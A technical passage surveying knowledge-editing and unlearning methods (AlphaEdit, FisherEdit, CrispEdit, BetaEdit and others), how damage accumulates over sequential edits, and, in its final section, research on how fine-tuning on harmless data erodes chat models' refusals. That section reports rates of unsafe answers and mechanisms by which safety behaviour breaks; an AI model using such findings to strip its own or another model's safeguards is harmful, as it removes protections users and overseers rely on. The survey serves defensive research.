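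In practice, even the protected keys don't get exact protection. Fang and colleagues build $K_0$ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so 100,000 keys will normally span every direction and leave no null space for an edit. The published method therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$, which measures how much the protected keys use it, is no more than 0.01. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which merges edits from several parties, points out that edits confined to an approximate null space can still affect the protected keys. With this cut-off, the combined change across those keys can be up to a tenth of the update's size. The cut-off also protects common directions better than rare ones, because a direction that only one protected fact uses tends to have a small eigenvalue.

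Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the test with the released code. The table gives percentages.

| | Edited fact | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
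| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, and the reproduction confirmed its scores, but specificity still fell by more than 20 points. This drop is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees little about the neighbours in CounterFact because they may not be among the protected facts.

All three scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so they can't detect a model that writes gibberish. On a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference, the original paper reported 32.4 after editing and the reproduction got 3.4. Much of that gap can't be due to editing, since the unedited model scored only 3.6 in the reproduction, compared with 24.1 in the original. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the code that generates text. Replacing it brought the unedited scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherently.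 Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

AlphaEdit did not succeed on every newer model. On Qwen2.5-3B it made 99.8% of the edits, and specificity dropped by only four points. On Phi-3 it had almost no effect on the edited facts. On Gemma-2-2B the new answer was more likely than the old one for only 45% of edits, and specificity fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma's extra normalisation step, which rescales the block's output, breaks the method's assumptions. This could explain why the edits missed their targets, but not damage to a protected key, because rescaling an unchanged vector gives the same result as before. In the reproduction, protection also broke down at around 5,000 edits, and Llama-3-8B became worse at judging which requests to refuse.

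### How much the projector contributes

Yang, Fu and colleagues argue in *FisherEdit* (2026) that AlphaEdit works mainly for a different reason from the one its designers gave. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceed the default cut-off, so the projector is almost the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. When they switched the projector off, the scores for edited facts, paraphrases and specificity barely changed in most of the settings they tried.

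The penalty on the size of the update had a much larger effect. With the projector fixed, raising the penalty's weight from $10^{-5}$ to 10 took AlphaEdit from collapse to good scores on all three measures. At $10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as the edits went on.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the cut-off so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but the scores for edited facts and paraphrases dropped sharply. The two-key example shows why. With a size penalty of weight $\lambda$, the projected update delivers only a share

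$$\frac{1-c^2}{1-c^2+\lambda}$$

of the intended change. For $\lambda=1$, AlphaEdit's default, that is 39% at an overlap of 0.6 and 2% at 0.99. (Real keys don't have length 1, so the actual shares differ.) The exact update would have to be large, and the penalty prevents it from getting large, so the edit fails.

The next table gives results, as percentages, for 975 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FisherEdit, the paper's own method, gives each weight a separate penalty.

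| Method | Penalty weight | Edited fact | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, default | 1 | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 75.0 |
| Equal penalty, no projector | 0.001 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

The size penalty seems to be what keeps the model from collapsing, though the projector may still give neighbours a little protection. Once the penalty is strong enough to prevent collapse, its exact weight hardly matters, since a thousandfold change moved AlphaEdit's average score by only 0.8 points. At a weight of 0.001, AlphaEdit's specificity was 2.7 points higher than that of the equal penalty without a projector, and by their formulas the two methods differ only in the projector. The results come from separate experiments, so some other setting may also have differed, but the gap is much larger than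 the variation between repeated runs.

### Protecting what the predictions depend on

FisherEdit drops the projector and minimises

$$\lVert\Delta K_1-R\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta K_p\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2,$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the estimated Fisher information of one weight. The last term is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, which approximates the KL divergence that an update causes. Here it has an exact solution, which the editor can compute separately for each row of the matrix.

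MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect an input direction if ordinary text uses it. Fisher information also accounts for the layer's output, so a weight counts as sensitive only if protected text uses its input and the model's predictions depend on its output. But like elastic weight consolidation, FisherEdit ignores interactions between weights. In the two-key example, the protected key $(1,0)$ makes only the first weight sensitive, and the penalty works well. If the protected key were $(0.71,0.71)$, both weights would be equally sensitive, and the penalty would give that key no special protection.

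In the table, FisherEdit does less damage to neighbours than default AlphaEdit, but most of that lead disappeared when Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three different orders of edits. Average specificity was then 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit had a clearer advantage on this model with paraphrases, where it scored 92.7% against AlphaEdit's 90.2%. The sensitivities still carry useful information, since replacing those of the most sensitive 1% of weights with a typical value lowered specificity by 1.7 points.

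Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, keep a projector but base it on curvature, which measures how fast the loss on protected text rises as the weights move in a given direction. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts and removes the high-curvature part of every training step. For a language model, the curvature matrix it uses is the Fisher matrix, including interactions that FisherEdit leaves out. CrispEdit approximates this matrix for each layer by

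$$G\approx A\otimes S.$$

$A$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over protected text, the same statistic that MEMIT uses. $S$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on each direction of the layer's output. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the curvature for each pair of input and output directions is the product of their eigenvalues. If protected text uses an input direction heavily (eigenvalue 10) but the predictions barely depend on an output direction (eigenvalue 0.001), their curvature is 0.01, so CrispEdit could allow a change there that a strict projection on keys would block.

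Ikram and colleagues prove that any update to a layer in the exact null space of the protected keys also has zero curvature. CrispEdit can therefore choose from at least as many updates as a method restricted to that null space. The guarantee is weaker for the additional updates, because curvature describes only small changes near the original weights, whereas the null-space guarantee holds for updates of any size. The proof doesn't cover the approximations both methods use in practice.

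They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another model grade the edited model's written answers, which is a harder test than comparing two probabilities. The table gives percentages. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Method | Edited fact | Paraphrases | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 1.2 | 1.0 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.3 | 6.0 | 67.4 | 18.0 |
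| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 57.0 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 55.9 | 69.3 | 76.5 |

CrispEdit preserved general ability far better than AlphaEdit here. Fang and colleagues had reported no such loss with AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits, although their tests also included MMLU. The two papers may have run MMLU differently or edited different versions of the model. CrispEdit also changed layers 19 to 23, while AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8 in its published settings, so curvature may not explain the whole difference. Curvature does explain part of CrispEdit's result, since removing the projection badly damaged general ability.

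Which method gets more edited facts right depends on the prompt. Each question in the table came with a short instruction to answer it. Without that instruction, AlphaEdit got 50.5% of the edited facts right and CrispEdit got 38.4%. The comparison also does not test neighbouring facts.

### What each method needs as protected data

| Method | Protected data in the main tests | What the editor computes from it |
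|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | A sample of inputs to the layer | How strongly the keys use each direction |
| AlphaEdit | 100,000 Wikipedia facts | A projector for each edited layer |
| FisherEdit | 1,000 MMLU questions | A sensitivity for each edited weight |
| CrispEdit | Usually 10,000 Wikipedia samples | Two matrices for each edited layer |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit only need to run the model on the text and record the keys. FisherEdit and CrispEdit also need gradients, which take more computation per example, but they can use far fewer examples. FisherEdit's specificity fell from 75.1% to 74.2% when it used 50 questions instead of 1,000, and CrispEdit still preserved general ability with 100 samples. Yang and colleagues took 10.8 hours to prepare AlphaEdit for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 18 minutes to prepare FisherEdit. A developer can reuse the result of this preparation for later edits.

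None of this protected data depends on which fact the developer wants to edit. Adding a few important neighbours to 100,000 other facts would hardly change the average. A developer could instead build a separate projector from those neighbours alone. Fifty keys span at most 50 of Llama-3-8B's 14,336 directions, so protecting them exactly leaves most directions free for the edit. The developer can then use the formula $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ to calculate in advance how many times larger the weight change must be, where $c$ is the share of the edited key's length that lies in the protected directions. If $c$ is close to 1, it is probably better to allow the neighbours a small change.

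In AlphaEdit, however, no projector can separate two facts about the same subject. Like ROME, MEMIT and FisherEdit, AlphaEdit takes the key at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has processed the rest of the sentence. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore produce the same key at that token. Whether an edit to his sport preserves his birthplace depends on the new value that the editor chooses, and protecting other keys doesn't constrain that choice. CrispEdit doesn't depend on the subject's key, because it fine-tunes the model directly on the new facts.

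## How damage accumulates over many edits

A developer who maintains a model for years will edit it many times, and a method that does no visible harm in one edit can ruin the model in a thousand. If $\Delta_t$ is the change that edit $t$ makes to a weight matrix, the size of the total change after $T$ edits satisfies

$$\Big\lVert\sum_t\Delta_t\Big\rVert^2=\sum_t\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2+2\sum_{s<t}\langle\Delta_s,\Delta_t\rangle.$$

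A thousand edits of size 1 add up to about 32 if they are all at right angles to each other, and to 1,000 if they all point the same way. The simplest edit to a single fact is $\Delta_t=r_tk_t^\top$, where $k_t$ is the edited key and $r_t$ is the change in the layer's output. The inner product of two such edits is $(r_s\cdot r_t)(k_s\cdot k_t)$, so two edits reinforce each other when their keys overlap and their output changes point in similar directions.

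### Gradual and sudden collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports the effects of making CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time, never editing the same subject twice. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily, and the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the earlier edits, fail the language tasks and stop accepting new facts. With MEMIT, this collapse happened in GPT-J after about 1,400 edits.

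The two collapses had different causes. The edit that broke a model under ROME also broke a fresh copy when the researchers applied it there, moving the layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They call this a disabling edit. The edit that broke the MEMIT model did not break a fresh copy, so that damage must have built up over the sequence of edits.

A month later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, counted the disabling edits. They applied ROME to CounterFact facts, starting from the original model each time, and treated a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. This happened with 85 facts on GPT-J (about 0.4% of the dataset), 77 on GPT-2 XL and 21 on Llama-2-7B. At GPT-J's rate, the chance of at least one disabling edit is 32% in 100 random edits and 98% in 1,000, which fits the range where Gupta and colleagues saw ROME collapse.

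Yang and colleagues then applied edits in sequence, once with 107 hard facts, each of which had broken at least one model, and once with 107 normal facts. On Llama-2-7B, ROME raised perplexity only from 37.3 to 37.5 with the normal facts, but to more than 100 billion with the hard ones. MEMIT raised it to 99.8 even with the normal facts.

The usual test of side effects, which checks whether unrelated facts stay the same, can miss a model's collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 but got a perfect score on this test. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity after every edit, for which 50 sentences are enough. If perplexity jumps, the developer can undo the last edit, though this does little about damage that has built up over hundreds of edits.

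Growth of the weights is another warning sign. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sum of the absolute weights in GPT-2 XL's edited layer grew by 317% over a sequence of ROME edits and by 61% with MEMIT, but changed by at most 0.27% in ordinary fine-tuning. A small change in this sum does not prove that a model is intact, because some weights can grow while others shrink.

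### Leakage through an approximate null space

AlphaEdit's projection protects facts only approximately. The protected keys together have at least a small component in every direction, so the true null space contains only the zero vector, and AlphaEdit has to edit in the directions where those components are smallest. An exact projection would leave the protected keys' outputs unchanged after any number of edits, but these edits can introduce errors. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how the errors add up.

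Liu and colleagues define leakage as the resulting change in the protected outputs. If $\Delta$ is the total change so far, and $WK_0=V_0$ before editing, the leakage is

$$\lVert(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert=\lVert\Delta K_0\rVert.$$

The method treats a direction as free if its singular value is below 0.02. With this threshold, leakage can reach 14% of the total weight change, so it is small for a single small edit but can become large over a long sequence of edits.

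Over the course of 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projector. Their different penalties may explain why. MEMIT penalizes movement in each direction by 15,000 times that direction's singular value, so the penalty is still about 300 when the singular value is just below AlphaEdit's threshold. AlphaEdit drops this penalty and keeps only a flat one on the size of the update, which the BetaEdit paper sets to 10.

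### Protecting earlier edits

A history-aware update adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set. For MEMIT, it is

$$\Delta_t=r_tk_t^\top\Big(k_tk_t^\top+\sum_{s<t}k_sk_s^\top+\lambda K_0K_0^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Suppose that $\lambda K_0K_0^\top$ is the identity matrix, and that 1,000 edits all use the same key of length 1 and are each meant to add the same change of size 1. Without the sum over earlier keys, each edit achieves half of its intended change, and the weights move by 500 in total. With the sum, edit $t$ achieves only $1/(t+1)$ of its intended change, so the weights move by about 6.5 in total and the last edit achieves just 0.1% of its intended change. If the keys are all at right angles to each other, including the sum makes no difference.

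Liu and colleagues prove that the total weight change is smaller with history than without it if the edits are non-conflicting, meaning that $\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle\ge0$ for every pair. This assumption excludes cases where one edit changes the capital of France to London and another changes it back, since those changes could cancel out. Real edits may not always satisfy it, because even unrelated updates can have a slightly negative inner product. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the reduction, and it requires some overlap between keys, since the two totals are otherwise equal.

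In their tests, protecting the earlier edits' keys kept the total change smaller. Doubling MEMIT's penalty on old keys or replacing the earlier edits' keys with random ones also slowed the growth, but both made the edits less successful. The benefit therefore depends on protecting the right keys, not just on a stronger penalty.

BetaEdit combines this history with two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty on leakage and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that new edits also avoid directions used by earlier ones. The table gives percentages for CounterFact edits made one at a time to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All three methods protect earlier edits. Specificity was about 22% before editing, because this version of the test counts a neighbouring fact as correct only if the right answer is the model's top prediction.

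| Method | Edited facts after 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Specificity after 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 |

BetaEdit was the only one of eleven methods that still worked after 10,000 edits in this test, but by then its specificity had fallen by more than half. The later damage barely affected MMLU scores, which fell from 59.0 to 57.4 between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, while specificity fell by a third. Whether the other methods collapse also depends on which facts are edited. On ZsRE, a set of true facts in question form, MEMIT still recalled 93.2% after 10,000 edits to the same model, compared with 96.6% for BetaEdit.

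On CounterFact, removing either of BetaEdit's two changes made Llama-3 collapse within 5,000 edits. MEMIT, with a heavier penalty and no projector, made 5,000 edits without causing a collapse, which suggests that over a long sequence the penalty matters more than a projector fixed at the start.

BetaEdit needs the edits to have different keys. Liu and colleagues tried taking each key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits, only 54.7% held, and by 2,000 the model had collapsed. Several edits to one subject also share a key, so they should cause the same problem.

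*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) updates the projector after every edit or batch by removing the directions that edit or batch used. After 2,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. The paper also proves that interference with earlier edits is at most proportional to the projector's accumulated error. But its limit on that error gains a term with every update, so over a long sequence the guarantee can become too weak to be useful.

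After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one for 98.3% of facts, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. Ranking the two answers at random would score 50%, so AlphaEdit's result is less of an improvement on its zero in the BetaEdit test than it appears. The batches also meant that each method changed the weights 100 times instead of 10,000.

### Repeated unlearning requests

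Unlearning requests also overlap. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIT to Forget* that unlearning similar documents repeatedly lowers the probability of the same common words, until the model can no longer use them. They sent Llama-3-8B 300 requests in sequence and compared its behaviour on retained material with that of a reference model that had never learned the forgotten material. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Gradient ascent had fallen to 0 by the 60th request. After all 300, NPO with a KL penalty scored 0.60, and their method, FIT, scored 0.71.

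FIT skips passages that repeat earlier requests, uses gentler losses on the requests the model is most sensitive to, and updates only the quarter of layers that matter most for each request. Without the sensitivity-based choice of loss, the retained score dropped to 0.07, although MMLU was still 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the reference model.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, keep later updates from disturbing material the model has already forgotten. Unlearning it further would damage the model for no benefit, and training on retained text could bring it back. Their method, COP, stores the main directions of the activations from each forget set and removes them from later updates. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with five requests, each to forget two of the fictional authors in TOFU. The table shows overall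 utility, which was 0.599 before unlearning.

| Method | After request 1 | After request 3 | After request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.288 | 0.159 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.535 | 0.496 |
| NPO with COP | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.532 |

Belieni and colleagues prove that outputs on a forgotten example stay exactly the same if the stored directions cover all its activations, every trainable weight belongs to a projected linear layer, and the projection applies to the final update. Their experiments relax all three conditions, so the protection in them is approximate. Protecting earlier edits also leaves less room for later ones. Each request can add up to 256 stored directions per layer, and many layers of this model have only 2,048 input directions, so eight requests could prevent any further change to those layers.

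Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes ALKN, a method designed for repeated unlearning requests. It scored 0.62 on retained material after 300 requests in the FIT experiments, but its utility fell to 0.004 after five requests in the COP experiments. The two scores measure different things, but only the COP score indicates a ruined model.

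### A hundred removals in three orders

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports removing 100 memorised passages from OLMo-7B one after another without restoring the weights. The method, OVE-MA, changes what a few neurons add to the model's activations so that the next words of a passage become less likely. The paper compares it with REVS, an earlier method that makes about 75 times as many updates per passage. The table shows the average over three orderings of the same 100 requests. Perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.59, and the accuracy changes are in percentage points.

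| Removals | OVE-MA: rise in perplexity | OVE-MA: change in factual accuracy | REVS: rise in perplexity | REVS: change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | +0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 0.93 | −1.0 | 0.59 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 1.30 | −1.3 | 0.98 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 52.88 | −15.3 | 2.10 | −0.8 |

General tests on single removals would not have predicted how much damage OVE-MA could do over 100 removals. When the researchers restored the original weights after each request, OVE-MA raised the average loss on Wikipedia text by 0.0012 nats and REVS by 0.0020, so OVE-MA looked safer. If those losses simply added up, 100 removals would raise perplexity by about 2.2 with OVE-MA and 3.7 with REVS. When the removals accumulated, REVS raised perplexity by less than 3.7 in all three orders, while OVE-MA raised it by 1.5 in one order and 108 in another.

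A test closer to the target did show early signs of damage. On other passages that required the same next words, a single OVE-MA removal spoiled an average of 19% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 4% for REVS. OVE-MA was also more thorough, leaving 3.7% of the target passages recoverable after 100 removals, compared with 26% for REVS. By then OVE-MA had moved the weights about four times as far as REVS, despite making far fewer updates.

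### A budget for total change

If each edit lowers accuracy on neighbouring questions by 0.05 points, a comparison with the previous version would probably miss the drop every time, but 1,000 such edits would lower accuracy by 50 points. A limit on damage should therefore apply to the total, measured against the original model.

The total weight change is easy to track, but nobody has found a safe limit that holds across models and methods. It can also give little warning of collapse. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the distance from the original weights rose slowly and then shot up when the model collapsed, while scores on neighbouring facts had been falling since early in the sequence of edits. A developer would do better to limit the accuracy loss or KL divergence on neighbouring facts kept out of the edits, and use the total weight change as a second check.

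Once the edits have used up the budget, the developer can go back to the original weights and apply all the edits requested so far at once. For facts, this may be much safer. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J at once, with almost no loss on unrelated facts. When Liu and colleagues used it to make 10,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J one at a time, recall of the edited facts and accuracy on unrelated ones both fell to zero, even with earlier edits protected. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.

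The case for restarting is less clear in unlearning. The ALKN paper reports that, at similar levels of forgetting, handling requests in sequence reduces utility more than unlearning each one independently. This shows that the requests interact, but some of the same interactions might occur in a joint edit. Restarting also requires the developer to keep every forget set, which may be unacceptable if people have asked for their data to be deleted. A developer who deletes those sets can keep only summaries, such as COP's stored directions, which help protect earlier removals but can't reverse existing damage.

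Repeating the same edits in the same order from the original weights would reproduce the same damage. A restart helps only if the developer changes something, for example by solving for all the edits jointly or dropping redundant requests. Even changing the order can make a large difference, as the three runs of OVE-MA show.

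## Why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour, and what preserves it

A damage budget that covers only neighbouring facts can miss a change in what the model refuses. Training a chat model on ordinary, harmless examples often makes it more likely to answer harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found this in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning them on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Harmless data did less damage than harmful data, but even developers who avoid harmful data often train on collections like these.

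A targeted edit is also a round of training, usually on text that has nothing to do with refusals, so it can cause the same loss. (Emergent misalignment is a different problem, because it starts from training data that is itself bad, such as insecure code.)

### How large the loss is

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and then gave them the harmful requests from the HEx-PHI safety test. Another model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer, then accuracy on MMLU.

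| Model and training | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

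Fine-tuning every weight on 100 harmless examples undid most refusals. General knowledge suffered too, though less. Llama's share of safe responses fell by about three-quarters, while it lost about a third of its margin over guessing on MMLU. After 5,000 examples, its MMLU score was barely above guessing, so by then the damage was broad. A lower learning rate might have preserved much of both the safety behaviour and the knowledge. With LoRA, safety behaviour held up far better after 100 examples, but on Llama much of that protection was gone after 5,000.

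Extra refusal training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained two further versions of Llama, one on 256 safety examples and the other on 10,000, until neither gave any unsafe answers on the test. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, they gave unsafe answers 85.7% and 59.6% of the time, respectively. A perfect safety score before an edit evidently doesn't show that refusals will survive it.

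These figures depend heavily on details that papers often leave out. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 440 unsafe instructions. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model complied with 73% of the instructions and another with 82%. Scores also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly, generally more so after fine-tuning. Sampling answers more randomly raised the average score for Llama but made no clear difference for Mistral. One run per method is therefore not enough to show that a defence lowers compliance by five percentage points.

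A response can also count as compliance without being harmful. One fine-tuned Llama model produced a remark about the economy when asked for insults to use on a relative, and the automatic judge counted this as compliance.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the paper's download links lead to the versions without that training. If they tested those versions, part of the rise may have occurred only because the models learned to follow instructions of every kind. GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model they tested, complied with fewer unsafe instructions after fine-tuning. They attribute this to safeguards that OpenAI adds to its fine-tuning service, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the training itself.

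### Training examples that conflict with refusing

One explanation is that fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour through particular examples whose gradients conflict with those for refusing. He et al. (2024) proposed that a small number of such examples cause most of the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that a filter for toxic text won't find them because their content is harmless.

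Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three versions of Llama on either 100 random Alpaca examples or the 100 that conflicted least with refusing, according to each of two published ranking methods. The average rate of unsafe answers was 74% with random examples, 54% with the least-conflicting examples under one ranking and 66% under the other. They conclude that conflict affects how much safety is lost but isn't necessary for the loss. That seems right, but they overstate the case in their introduction by calling the damage from the different subsets comparable, since a 20-point drop is large for a change in the data alone.

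*DataShield* (2026) reports a better result with a different ranking, which scores each example by how far it shifts the model's activations toward compliance. After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, models were at least as safe as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, because those examples may push the model away from compliance and so act as mild safety training. Either way, a developer can reduce the damage by choosing which examples to train on.

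The 54% that remained after careful selection suggests that conflict is not the only cause of the harm, or that the rankings miss much of the conflict. If conflict were the only cause, null-space protection should work well, because the harm would come from the part of each step that points along directions refusals depend on, which a projector could remove.

### Safety directions that also carry useful learning

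A projector can only spare refusals cheaply if the directions they depend on are different from those that useful learning needs. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They started from the change that post-training had made to each weight matrix,

$$\Delta_A=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}},$$

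and ranked its directions by size. If $P_k$ projects onto the top $k$ of them, a later update $\Delta$ splits into $P_k\Delta$, which lies in the supposed safety directions, and $(I-P_k)\Delta$, which avoids them.

They trained the models on maths problems mixed with some harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update, but couldn't separate it from the part that improved maths. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full update raised the maths score from 0.47 to 0.60 and the harm score from 1.55 to 2.16, on a scale from 1 to 5. With only half of the directions, selected by their rank in $\Delta_A$, the scores were 0.55 and 1.80. With a random half, they were 0.53 and 1.63. The ranking selected directions that matter more for both maths and harm, so it couldn't be used to remove the harm while keeping the maths improvement.

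The overlaps between updates led to the same conclusion. The update from harmful training overlapped most with the update from harmless maths training. If safety had its own directions, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, since both act on safety. When Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the test with models trained only on safe responses, the maths update was closer to the safety update than the harmful update was.

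These tests used harmful data, so they are only indirect evidence about how harmless training weakens safety behaviour. They also compare large, dominant sets of directions, so they could miss a narrow one. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the activations mediates refusal, and these tests don't rule that out.

Null-space protection still gives an exact guarantee for protected inputs. But if harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activations, as Ponkshe and colleagues also found, protecting one set blocks much of what the model could learn about the other. The protected update then has to be larger or achieve less, as with two overlapping keys.

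### Curvature that steers training towards refusals

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning starts out nearly as safe for refusals as a random update, but becomes less safe because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. A random update should hardly ever affect refusals. If refusals depend on 1,000 directions in a model with three billion weights, only about one three-millionth of the update's squared length would lie in those directions.

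A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let $a$ be movement in the direction that helps the new task and $s$ movement in the direction that refusals depend on. Near the starting point, let the fine-tuning loss be $-a+c\,a\,s$. At $a=s=0$ its gradient is $(-1,0)$, so the first step leaves refusals alone. Gradient descent then follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=1-cs,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=-ca.$$

At first $a\approx t$, which gives $s\approx-\tfrac12ct^2$. If the loss on refusals is $\tfrac12fs^2$, where $f$ is the Fisher information in that direction, it grows as

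$$\tfrac18\,f c^2t^4.$$

Training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage. A developer who checked the first few steps would see almost nothing.

The general argument expands the path of the weights in the same way. With $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\theta^*$ the starting weights,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*\approx-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

If $g$ has almost no component in the sensitive directions, the second term dominates. Springer and colleagues prove that movement in those directions, weighted by Fisher information, is at least about $\tfrac12\gamma t^2-\varepsilon t$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the curvature bends the path into those directions and $\varepsilon$ limits the initial component. Since the loss is half the square of this movement, it grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of time when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Otherwise the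 bound is negative until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, and before that point ordinary first-order drift may cause most of the damage. The theorem covers only small movements and assumes that curvature is concentrated in a few directions and that $\gamma$ is not zero.

The paper's experiments support parts of this. Curvature was concentrated in few directions. A score for how far each finished update extended into those directions separated most of the risky training sets from the harmless ones when training changed all the weights, but it did not predict harm under LoRA. The experiments didn't track damage over the course of training, so the fourth-power growth in damage is still a prediction. Damage is also less inevitable than the paper suggests. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or 100 maths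 problems.

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection gives only temporary protection. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it describes ordinary gradient descent with no projector. In the two-weight model, a projector that removes the $s$ component of every step keeps $s$ at exactly zero, whatever the curvature. The projector fails only if the sensitive direction rotates as the weights change. Springer and colleagues say it does rotate, but their analysis treats the rotation as a minor correction. Their argument applies better to a developer who checks once that an update looks harmless and then trains without constraints.

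### Recognition that no longer leads to refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but that this recognition no longer controls the answer. They call the link between recognition and answer "routing", and they locate the break in the last layers.

One piece of evidence comes from decoding the activations at each layer as if that layer were the last. In the safe model, the scores of words that begin a refusal rise towards the last layers and end up highest. After harmless fine-tuning, these scores still rise, but those of words that begin a compliant answer rise earlier and end up higher.

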